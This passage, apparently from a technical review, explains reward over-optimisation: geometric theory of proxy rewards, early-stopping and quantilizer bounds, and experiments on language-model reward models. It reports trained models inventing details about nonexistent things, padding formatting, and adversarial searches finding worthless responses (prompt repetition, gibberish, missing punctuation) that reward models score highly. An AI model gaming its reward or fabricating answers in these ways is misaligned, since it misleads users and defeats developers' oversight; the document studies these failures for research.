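The van's policy starts by picking speeds at random. From there, the proxy rises fastest if x increases twice as quickly as y, so the policy moves in that direction until x reaches 1, at the edge of the square. Only y can still increase after that, so the policy moves along the edge to the corner.

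| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Path meets the edge | 1.00 | 0.75 | 5.5 | 1.75 |
| Corner with the highest proxy return | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 1.00 |

The true return more than triples and then falls. The best policy, fast on the motorway and slow in town, has a true return of 4.

The proxy points 26.6° above the x-axis and the true reward points 36.9° below it, so the angle between them is 63.4°. Because this is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction raises the true return at first. At the edge, further movement along the x-axis is blocked. Only the upward part of the proxy's direction remains, and moving upward lowers the true return. If the true reward had been within 26.6° of the proxy, it could not have pointed below the x-axis, and following the edge would not have lowered the true return.

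Karwowski and colleagues give this explanation for polytopes of any dimension. They measure the angle between the two rewards using only the parts that can distinguish between policies, so an angle of zero means the rewards rank all policies identically. The path of steepest ascent may meet many faces, and each turn may lower the true return. A fall is possible only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. The proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch of the path to the next, so later stretches are less closely aligned with the proxy, which makes a fall more likely.

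Real training only roughly follows steepest ascent. With Boltzmann weighting, the van's policy cuts the corner. As k increases, the true return peaks at about 1.37 near k = 0.65, then falls towards 1.

Because the polytope has finitely many vertices, a gradual change in the proxy can make the end point jump. If the proxy's weight on speed in town rises from slightly below zero to slightly above it, the optimum switches from the best corner to one with a true return of 1. The end point could jump in the same way on the straight frontier in the restaurant example.

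### How often this happened in simulated worlds

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in four kinds of small simulated worlds: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff along one side, worlds with random transitions between up to 512 situations, and branching trees. In each world they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The experiment had 30,400 data points.

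The experiments varied optimisation pressure in two ways, each with a setting α. A larger α makes the policy more random. One method adds α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, a measure of their randomness, to the reward at each step. The other uses a Boltzmann policy, which chooses action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the best return available after taking that action. For a single decision, both methods are the same as Boltzmann weighting from a uniform start with k = 1/α. Over several steps, the second method weights actions in each situation rather than whole histories. The choice of method made little difference to the results.

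They measure over-optimisation by rescaling true return so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtracting the true return at the highest pressure from the highest true return reached at any pressure. On the steepest path, the van's true return drops by 0.75 out of a range of 7, so its over-optimisation is about 0.11.

True return fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Most drops were small, but a few were large. In follow-up experiments on random worlds, the average drop estimated from the fitted lines was about 0.03 or less, counting runs with no drop. When the proxy was farther from the true reward, drops were larger and true return peaked earlier. Drops were also slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to the future. The number of situations had no significant effect.

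The 19.3% figure depends on which worlds and rewards the experiments used. Blending in a random reward produces errors with no particular connection to what people care about, whereas real proxies often go wrong systematically, as the van's proxy did by ignoring pedestrians.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

If a developer knows that the true reward is within some angle θ of the proxy, they can stop before any such reward would fall. If φ is the angle between the proxy and the next move, the proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. The angle between the move and a candidate true reward is at most φ + θ, and the move lowers that reward only if this angle exceeds 90°. So no candidate reward can fall if φ + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ.

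The rule is therefore to stop before the first move that satisfies

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector.

The paper states the rule correctly, but its pseudocode reverses the inequality. If θ is a correct bound, the true return never falls before the stopping point. With steepest ascent, the rule also stops as late as is safe, because any further move would lower the return for at least one candidate.

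The van would stop at the edge, with a true return of 1.75, for any θ between 26.6° and 90°. That is the right place to stop if speed in town is harmful. But if the true return were 4x + y, continuing to the corner would raise it from 4.75 to 5, and a developer who had set θ at 30° would miss that gain.

The losses were often much larger in the experiments. The rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random worlds to 44% in the worlds with a cliff. The median loss in the random worlds was only about 0.1%. Among runs with a drop, the fitted average loss from stopping early was about 39% for the smallest drops and reached zero only for drops of about 0.21. Stopping early therefore helped on average only when over-optimisation was unusually severe.

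Outside an experiment, a developer also has to estimate the angle θ. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as it would be without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, and show that an agent can safely continue towards the best policy if it gets more accurate estimates whenever it needs them.

They also derive an objective that picks the policy with the best worst-case return over all rewards within θ of the proxy. Both approaches need the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation in large problems. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related worst-case method but trains a classifier to estimate ratios of occupancy measures instead.

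### Rewarding means as if they were ends

A small angle makes a fall less likely, but on some polytopes even a tiny angle is enough for the worst result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three situations. The agent spends most of its time in a common situation. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means to something else. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which is what people want. After the terminal goal it always returns to the common situation.

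The true rewards are 0 in the common situation, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large number M at the terminal goal. The agent maximises its long-run average reward per step. The polytope is now a triangle containing the possible long-run shares of time in each situation. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01, and suppose the proxy matches the true rewards except that it gives the instrumental goal +1 instead of −1.

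| Policy | Time at instrumental goal | Time at terminal goal | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common situation | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 100% | 0% | −1 | 1 |
| Always move on | 0.98% | 0.98% | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The policy that maximises the proxy reward is the worst one under the true reward. The agent reaches the instrumental goal and stays there, so it never reaches the terminal goal.

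The angle between these two rewards is only about 1°. The triangle is very flat because no policy can spend much time at the terminal goal, so a slight tilt in the reward is enough to change which corner is optimal. The average rewards that policies can achieve differ by at most 1.97, so an error of 2 is large here, even though it is small compared with a reward of 100. The earlier guarantee for proxies with small errors everywhere therefore doesn't help in this case.

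Marklund and colleagues study proxies that mix the true reward with the value of each situation, which is the reward the agent can expect from then on. However small the share of value, the agent ends up with the worst average reward if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example above, a share of just over 2% is enough.

Learning rewards from people's choices can produce this kind of mixture. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the usual method treats that preference as evidence of immediate reward. If every comparison is between single steps, and people judge each step by its reward plus the value of the state it ends in, the method learns the value function, up to a constant. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of a mixture is probably too restrictive for real settings. They cite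 a 2018 experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of going on to collect a key.

Rewarding progress doesn't have to cause this. A method that Ng and colleagues published in 1999 gives the agent a bonus for entering a promising situation and takes it back when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

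### Which proxies are safe for every policy?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that almost every proxy is hackable over the set of all policies, meaning that its return can rise while the true return falls. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, a step in some direction increases the proxy return and decreases the true return. The interior of the polytope has room for a small step in any direction, so some pair of policies always differs in this way. The argument fails only if the two rewards point the same way, or if one of them treats all policies as equal and so has no direction.

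If the van's proxy were 4x − 2.9y instead of 4x − 3y, it would have the same best policy as the true reward but would still count as hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues agree that it is arguably too strict. They note that it treats a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return the same as the reverse, although the first is usually less worrying. For example, a dishwashing agent's reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the agent is unlikely to solve it while learning to wash dishes.

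The problem remains even if we consider only policies within a fixed margin, however small, of the best proxy return, because some of them can still be changed slightly in any direction without leaving that set. The same is true of policies that are almost deterministic.

When the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies identically nor treats them all as equal. To find one, they gradually rotate the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently tie. The resulting proxy does not reverse the true reward's ranking of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they did, all the policies would tie at once.

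Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. Each clean room has a true value of 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy score and a lower true value than another. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true value.

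Even the unhackable proxy gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen. It also stops being unhackable if the robot can randomise. If the robot switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic with probability 0.9, its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.9 while its true return falls from 1 to 0.9.

Restricting the set further makes the guarantee easier to obtain but weaker. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for a set of two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. This rules out the case where the optimal policy scores higher than the reference under the repaired reward but is worse under the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover other policies the agent might pass through during training.

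An accurate reward can also lead to the wrong policy if the agent plans with a wrong model of the world, because the model gives it the wrong polytope. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such errors nearly always reverse the order of some policies, but it also proves a limit on how serious the reversals can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next situations is wrong by at most 0.001. When γ is 0.9, the model and the real world can rank two policies in opposite orders only if the gap between the policies' returns is at most about 0.09 in at least one of the two, out of a maximum return of 10. When γ is 0.99, the limit is about 9 out of 100. The limit therefore grows about a hundredfold when the agent looks ten times further ahead.

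## Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Developers usually learn the proxy they use to train a language model from people's choices between pairs of responses, rather than writing it out themselves. They then train the model to score well on it. Researchers can copy this process on a small scale while tracking a stand-in for true value, so they can use it to test the theory on real systems.

### From comparisons to a reward model

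A person sees a prompt and two responses, and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, learns scores that predict these choices. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer response y to response y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(g(y) − g(y′)))).

If one response scores 1 point higher than the other, the reward model gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. A 2-point lead raises that to 88%. Training minimises the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. For a single comparison, −ln P is 0.13 if the chosen response scored 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scored 2 points lower, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections.

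The comparisons constrain scores only for the kinds of response that people compared. For anything very different, the score is an extrapolation.

The second stage trains the language model itself. In the loop that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A copy of the original model supplies a KL penalty, so the full objective is to maximise

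E_q[g] − β D(q‖p),

where p is the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt and β is the weight on the penalty. This is the trade-off that earlier led to Boltzmann weighting, so the ideal result of training is that distribution with k = 1/β.

Typical penalties are light. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses β = 0.005 with scores measured in standard deviations, so k is 200. A response that scores one standard deviation higher than another ends up more likely unless it started out more than e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, times rarer. This still limits optimisation, because individual long responses are that rare. A particular response of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) could easily have a starting probability of e⁻⁸⁰⁰.

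### Where real training departs from the ideal

Computing the ideal distribution is impractical for a language model. Khalaf and colleagues point out that choosing even one token exactly would require adding up the weights of every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

Training works from samples instead. A run in the experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues has 600 steps with 512 responses each, or 307,200 responses in total. A response whose probability stayed below one in ten million throughout would have at most about a 3% chance of ever appearing, and training can't directly reward a response that never appears. It might still become likely if training first rewarded similar responses.

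Maier and colleagues divide the shortfall of any trained model into three parts. The network may be unable to represent the ideal solution, and the training data may differ from the situations that matter. The algorithm may also stop before it finds the best solution the network can represent, and developers often stop it early on purpose.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, a method that approximates the ideal without further training. It works like best-of-n but draws a random number of candidates, equal to one plus a Poisson variable. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the Boltzmann distribution with the same expected score.

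### The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding measurement of over-optimisation in language models. Having people judge every stage of every run would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The proxies were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 90,000 of these labels.

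Gao and colleagues then optimised language models against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They set its starting average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting distribution, the average gold scores fitted

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d),

where the constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

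For best-of-n, the derivative of the gold score is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b). It returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The table uses illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| d | KL divergence, in nats | Draws needed, roughly | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.00 |
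| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 |

For reinforcement learning, the derivative of the gold score is a − b − b ln d, so the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

If gold and proxy scores were jointly normal with correlation ρ, Boltzmann weighting would raise the gold score by exactly √2 ρ d. This is linear in d, so b would be zero. A positive b therefore suggests that the relationship between the scores gets worse among high-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute b mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. They link regressional failure to the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score.

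Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). But it can't hold for all d, because it falls without limit as d grows, whereas a model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses and so a lowest gold score. The fit therefore can't be used to work out where the decline would end.

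Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller b. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model would probably have peaked earlier if it had been better at exploiting the proxy.

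Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result could depend heavily on the training settings.

### One riddle at a time

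The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also list the responses that best-of-n selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Draws | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
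| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score rises, falls and recovers, and the strongest optimisation gives the best gold score in the list. A peak in the average gold score therefore doesn't mean that every prompt has one.

In the last row, the gold model correctly scores the pothole above the sponge. But it is a proxy for human judgement, so experiments of this kind can't detect any error that the gold model and the smaller model share.

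### What later experiments confirmed and corrected

The gold score also rises and then falls with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies rubric rewards, which score a response against a list of criteria. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240. By step 600 the proxy had risen to 72%, but the gold score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

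Khalaf and colleagues deliberately produced a fall in true reward. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy equal to true reward except among the top-scoring few per cent, where higher proxy scores meant lower true rewards. True reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. When the error affected the top 5%, a softer selection rule beat plain best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 draws onwards. This roughly matches theory, since 50 draws have about a 92% chance of including at least one response from the top 5%.

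They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then applied these proxies to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Nobody placed the proxies' errors by hand, yet true reward, measured by an established reward model, could still peak and then decline as optimisation increased. If a proxy disagreed with true reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimise at all.

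Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If responses have independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ, then with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise expected true value by more than

σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2M))).

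The result depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others. At best, one could pick the best of those 2M, and the highest of 2M normal draws is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then applied best-of-n and Boltzmann weighting to 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, but ln M explained 99.0% and fit slightly better than the square root when the labels contained noise. The evidence for the square root is clearer with the larger proxies. Under either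 fit, each doubling of the data adds little to the best gold score.

The same independence assumption made the information requirement for safe proxies so high. Reward models are trained mainly to generalise from compared responses to new ones, and the assumption rules this out. The formula still fits well, but it predicts a limit on the gain from optimisation rather than a decline.

### A plateau instead of a fall

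Wang, Du and colleagues trained small models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, against proxies built on the same families. They used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

One measure of over-optimisation is the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score doesn't match. If the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1, this share is 50%. By the end of training, the share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pair of models. Some mismatch is unavoidable with an inexact proxy, since the share is 1 − ρ from the start when the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ. But in one run the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, which a fixed correlation can't explain.

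They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with the penalty weight cut to 0.001, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at weights of 0.01 and 0.05. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. A plateau under a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the proxy would remain safe under stronger optimisation.

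Better proxies reduced the mismatch here too. With 64 draws, the unmatched share of the gain fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

Particular behaviours changed much more than the averages on ordinary prompts did. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the models 300 factual questions, plus questions about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist.

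| Model and proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invents details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained on Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained on Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained on Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained on Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

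Training on one proxy led to confidently made-up answers, and training on the other led to responses that typically explained how to look the answer up. The two proxies had almost the same accuracy, 79.8%, on comparisons held back from training, so this accuracy didn't determine which bad behaviour would take over.

### Compression and ties

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a general explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis. People value many things, such as truth, tone and safety, but a reward model compresses them into one score. Many behaviours then receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score equally if both look convincing. Strong optimisation pushes the model being trained towards whichever behaviour earns the score most easily. If developers then repair the proxy and the model adapts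 again, the proxy and the model may end up sharing blind spots rather than removing them.

Reducing a response's quality to a single number doesn't by itself imply that quality will decline under optimisation. As Wahi notes, a single number can still rank responses perfectly for a given task, and Boltzmann weighting doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with the same score.

The experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues comes close to testing the hypothesis. When a user suggested a wrong answer, responses that adopted it scored about the same under both proxies as responses that didn't, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18 standard deviations. Their gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 lower. This is the kind of compression the hypothesis describes, but training barely changed how often the models followed the suggestion. Under the Qwen proxy, responses with invented details initially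 scored 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than responses that honestly expressed uncertainty, and invented details became nearly universal. Both results match the Boltzmann formula.

The Llama proxy fits less well because it initially gave the Qwen model's inventions and honest answers the same score, yet training moved that model away from invention. The scores differed only on the trained model's responses, so scores from before training didn't predict the change.

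Formatting, such as headings and bulleted lists, accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain when the Qwen model trained on the Qwen proxy. In three series of publicly released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of responses with such formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training. This suggests the same pressures exist outside the experiment, although more formatting isn't always worse.

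### Searching for worthless responses with high scores

None of these experiments shows whether a reward model has the narrow false peaks that Cross and colleagues' theorem describes. Finding them takes a search designed for the purpose. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. The training reward is

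g₁ − λ g₂,

where g₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, g₂ is the score from the other one and λ is usually above 1. A response earns this reward only if g₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and otherwise it receives a penalty.

In a test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, an attack counted as a strict success if the response scored above average on the proxy but more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. The search succeeded on all 128 test prompts when the most promising of four attempts was kept for each. Ordinary training on the proxy produced such a response only 1.3% of the time, even when it ran for three times as long as the training that gave the best results. The model trained this way often still gave good responses, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

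Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if it produced a response that the reward model scored above an ordinary one but human judges thought was worse.

| Reward model | Success rate, ordinary over-optimisation | Success rate, search | Example of what the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | Responses that just repeat the prompt |
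| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | Responses without punctuation |

These figures come from 50 samples per method and depend on the judge. With a large language model as judge, the attack counted as successful on only 24% of prompts for the 70-billion-parameter reward model. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the same responses can also cause errors in model judges.

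The success rates measure how often a search finds a bad response, and such responses may still be extremely rare in ordinary output. *It Takes Two* (2024) reports that standard ways of altering a bad answer to outscore a good one tend to produce text that the language model would hardly ever write, and Kwa and colleagues' search for high-scoring text had a similar result. This would explain why ordinary training seldom reaches these responses.

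These results also do not show that the bad responses score highest. The search required only an above-average score, so a good response might still score higher than all of them.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data that ranked an ordinary response above an adversarial one, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their search for adversarial responses no longer succeeded. Language models could be trained on the new reward models for two to three times as many steps before quality declined, but their best performance improved only slightly. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike.

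This search can fail even when false peaks remain, because it relies on two reward models disagreeing and so misses any bad response that both overrate.

### How well the evidence fits the theory

The experiments support the account of why true value can rise before it falls. Gains come early, the proxy becomes less informative among high-scoring responses, and what the model learns depends on where the proxy's errors are. The experiments provide much less evidence about the end point of optimisation.

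Most optimisation against learned rewards stops far too early to put all the probability on one response. If the tokens of a 200-token response have an average surprise of one nat, putting all the probability on that response requires a KL divergence of 200 nats from the original model. Best-of-n with 60,000 draws reaches only about 10 nats, and OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about the same divergence in tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall. Wang, Du and colleagues tracked some runs as far as 64 nats and found that models settled on a kind of response, such as explaining how to look up an answer, so the probability was somewhat concentrated but still spread over many different texts.

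The measured losses are also small compared with what is possible. The adversarial responses that met the strict test had gold scores about two standard deviations or more below average. In the runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, the average gold score fell by at most a tenth of a standard deviation from its peak. The two experiments used different gold models, so this comparison is rough. All the experiments trained or sampled from language models with at most 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

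Testing the end point would require finding the highest-scoring response to a prompt and having people judge it. That response can be found exactly when responses are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes scoring every possible one-token response with ten open reward models, which identifies the true maximum over a bounded set. There are too many longer responses to check them all, so researchers have to rely on searches.

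A test that needs less computation could reuse the large pools of responses that Aouad and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues have already scored. In each pool, we could find the response with the highest proxy score and check whether its gold score ranks near the top, the middle or the bottom. By chance, that response would have the lowest gold score in a pool of 8,192 for about one prompt in 8,192, so a much higher rate would be evidence of catastrophic proxies. This test would miss false peaks too rare to appear in the pools.

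Researchers would need further measurements from training runs to tell whether a model's probability ends up on the worst response. They would have to estimate the lowest true value available for each prompt, because a fall from the peak alone doesn't show how close the model is to that minimum. They would also have to sample repeatedly from the trained model to see how often the same response comes up, and keep weakening the penalty until both that frequency and the KL divergence stop changing. They would need to report results for each prompt, since a model could reach the worst response on a few prompts while its average score barely moved.

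## What limits on optimisation guarantee

If nobody can check where unlimited optimisation would end, developers can stop well short of it. Marklund and colleagues showed that the right amount of optimisation can be safe and valuable, but finding that amount requires knowledge of true value. A limit is more useful if it guarantees something even when developers lack that knowledge.

### The exp(k) bound

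Scale the proxy so that every score lies between 0 and 1. Boltzmann weighting multiplies the starting probability of state x by exp(k g(x))/Z(k). The top of this fraction is at most exp(k). The bottom, Z(k), is the average of exp(k g) under the starting distribution, and exp(k g) is never below 1, so Z(k) is at least 1. No state's probability can therefore grow by more than a factor of exp(k), the fact behind the earlier guarantee for proxies that pass a test. For any set of states with starting probability v,

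probability after optimisation ≤ v exp(k).

Using the bound requires knowing v, but not which states are bad or how the proxy scores them. Suppose disasters start with a probability of one in a million. The table compares the bound with the results for the railway junction and for the worst case, where disasters score 1 and everything else scores 0.

| k | Bound | Worst case | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
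| 5 | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.0007% |
| 14 | none | 55% | 0.001% |
| 20 | none | 99.8% | 0.002% |

The bound passes 100% at k = ln(1/v), which is about 13.8 here, and guarantees nothing for larger k. A better proof couldn't fix this, because in the worst case the probability of disaster does approach 1. At the junction, the bound is far too high because the crash scores only 0.1 more than the best state.

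Keeping k below ln(δ/v) keeps the probability of disaster below δ. If disasters are ten times rarer at the start, this limit on k rises by only 2.3. The language model training described earlier had a k of 200 per standard deviation of score. Even if all the scores lay within one standard deviation, the bound would allow the probability of disaster to grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, so this guarantee can't be what keeps such training safe.

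### Quantilizers

Another approach is to limit the factor directly. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) does this by drawing at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the starting distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, suggests a starting distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. With that distribution, the quantilizer is a compromise between imitating a person and maximising the proxy.

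Rescaling divides the kept probabilities by q, so no state's probability exceeds p(x)/q. (If a state straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) Let c(x) be the harm in state x, which is never negative. Then

expected harm = the sum over x of (new probability of x) × c(x) ≤ (1/q) × the sum over x of p(x) c(x).

The last sum is the expected harm before optimisation. Drawing from the top 10% therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and drawing from the top 1% by at most 100.

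This matches the exp(k) bound when k = ln(1/q), so q = 1% corresponds to a k of about 4.6. But the quantilizer's limit doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. A false maximum with starting probability v gets a probability of at most v/q, however far its score exceeds the others.

A quantilizer also has the highest expected score of any method with the same limit, because it first gives the top-scoring states as much probability as the limit allows. At the junction, with a uniform start and a limit of 2, its expected score is 0.95. Boltzmann weighting reaches only about 0.90 when it has doubled the probability of the crash. The post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* puts both methods in one family. A quantilizer results from replacing the KL penalty behind Boltzmann weighting with a penalty on the logarithm of the largest factor by which any state's probability increases.

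According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. For example, it could draw outputs until one scores above the cut-off, which takes 1/q draws on average. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.

We can calculate the guarantee for Wahi's five outputs from earlier using proxy A, which overrates two rare outputs. If harm is the amount by which the proxy overrates an output, expected harm starts at 0.0227, and the guaranteed true value is the expected proxy score minus 0.0227/q.

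| Fraction kept, q | Expected proxy score | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.278 | 0.309 |
| 0.2 | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| 0.04 | 0.930 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| 0.005 | 1.000 | none | 0.100 |

At q = 0.2, the quantilizer does better than either Boltzmann weighting or best-of-n did at its peak, partly because the cut-off happens to fall just below the best output.

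### What a quantilizer needs, and what it gives up

The guarantee limits expected harm only relative to the starting distribution, so it offers little protection when that distribution is already harmful. Proxy B overrates a worthless output that the model already produces half the time. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer produces that output every time, and true value falls from 0.309 to zero. The bound still holds, but expected harm was 0.45 at the start, and doubling it to 0.9 is disastrous.

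Repetition weakens the limit too. If an agent quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times more likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing over whole policies avoids this compounding, but the agent then has to rank those policies.

The proof also fails if harm can be negative. Suppose half the states are worth 1,000 more than the proxy indicates and half are worth 1,000 less. The average error is zero, yet a quantilizer might select exactly the half that are worth less. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if the part of true value missing from the proxy has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. On a bounded set, measuring harm from the most favourable error keeps it from being negative,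 but ordinary states then count as somewhat harmful, and dividing by q magnifies that harm too.

The limit on disasters applies equally to excellent outcomes. In the post on Rényi divergence, an AI learns to imitate how a human fills in a Sudoku puzzle but can't reproduce the human's reasoning, so its imitation seldom solves the puzzle. A quantilizer that starts from this imitation will seldom solve it either, unless q is tiny.

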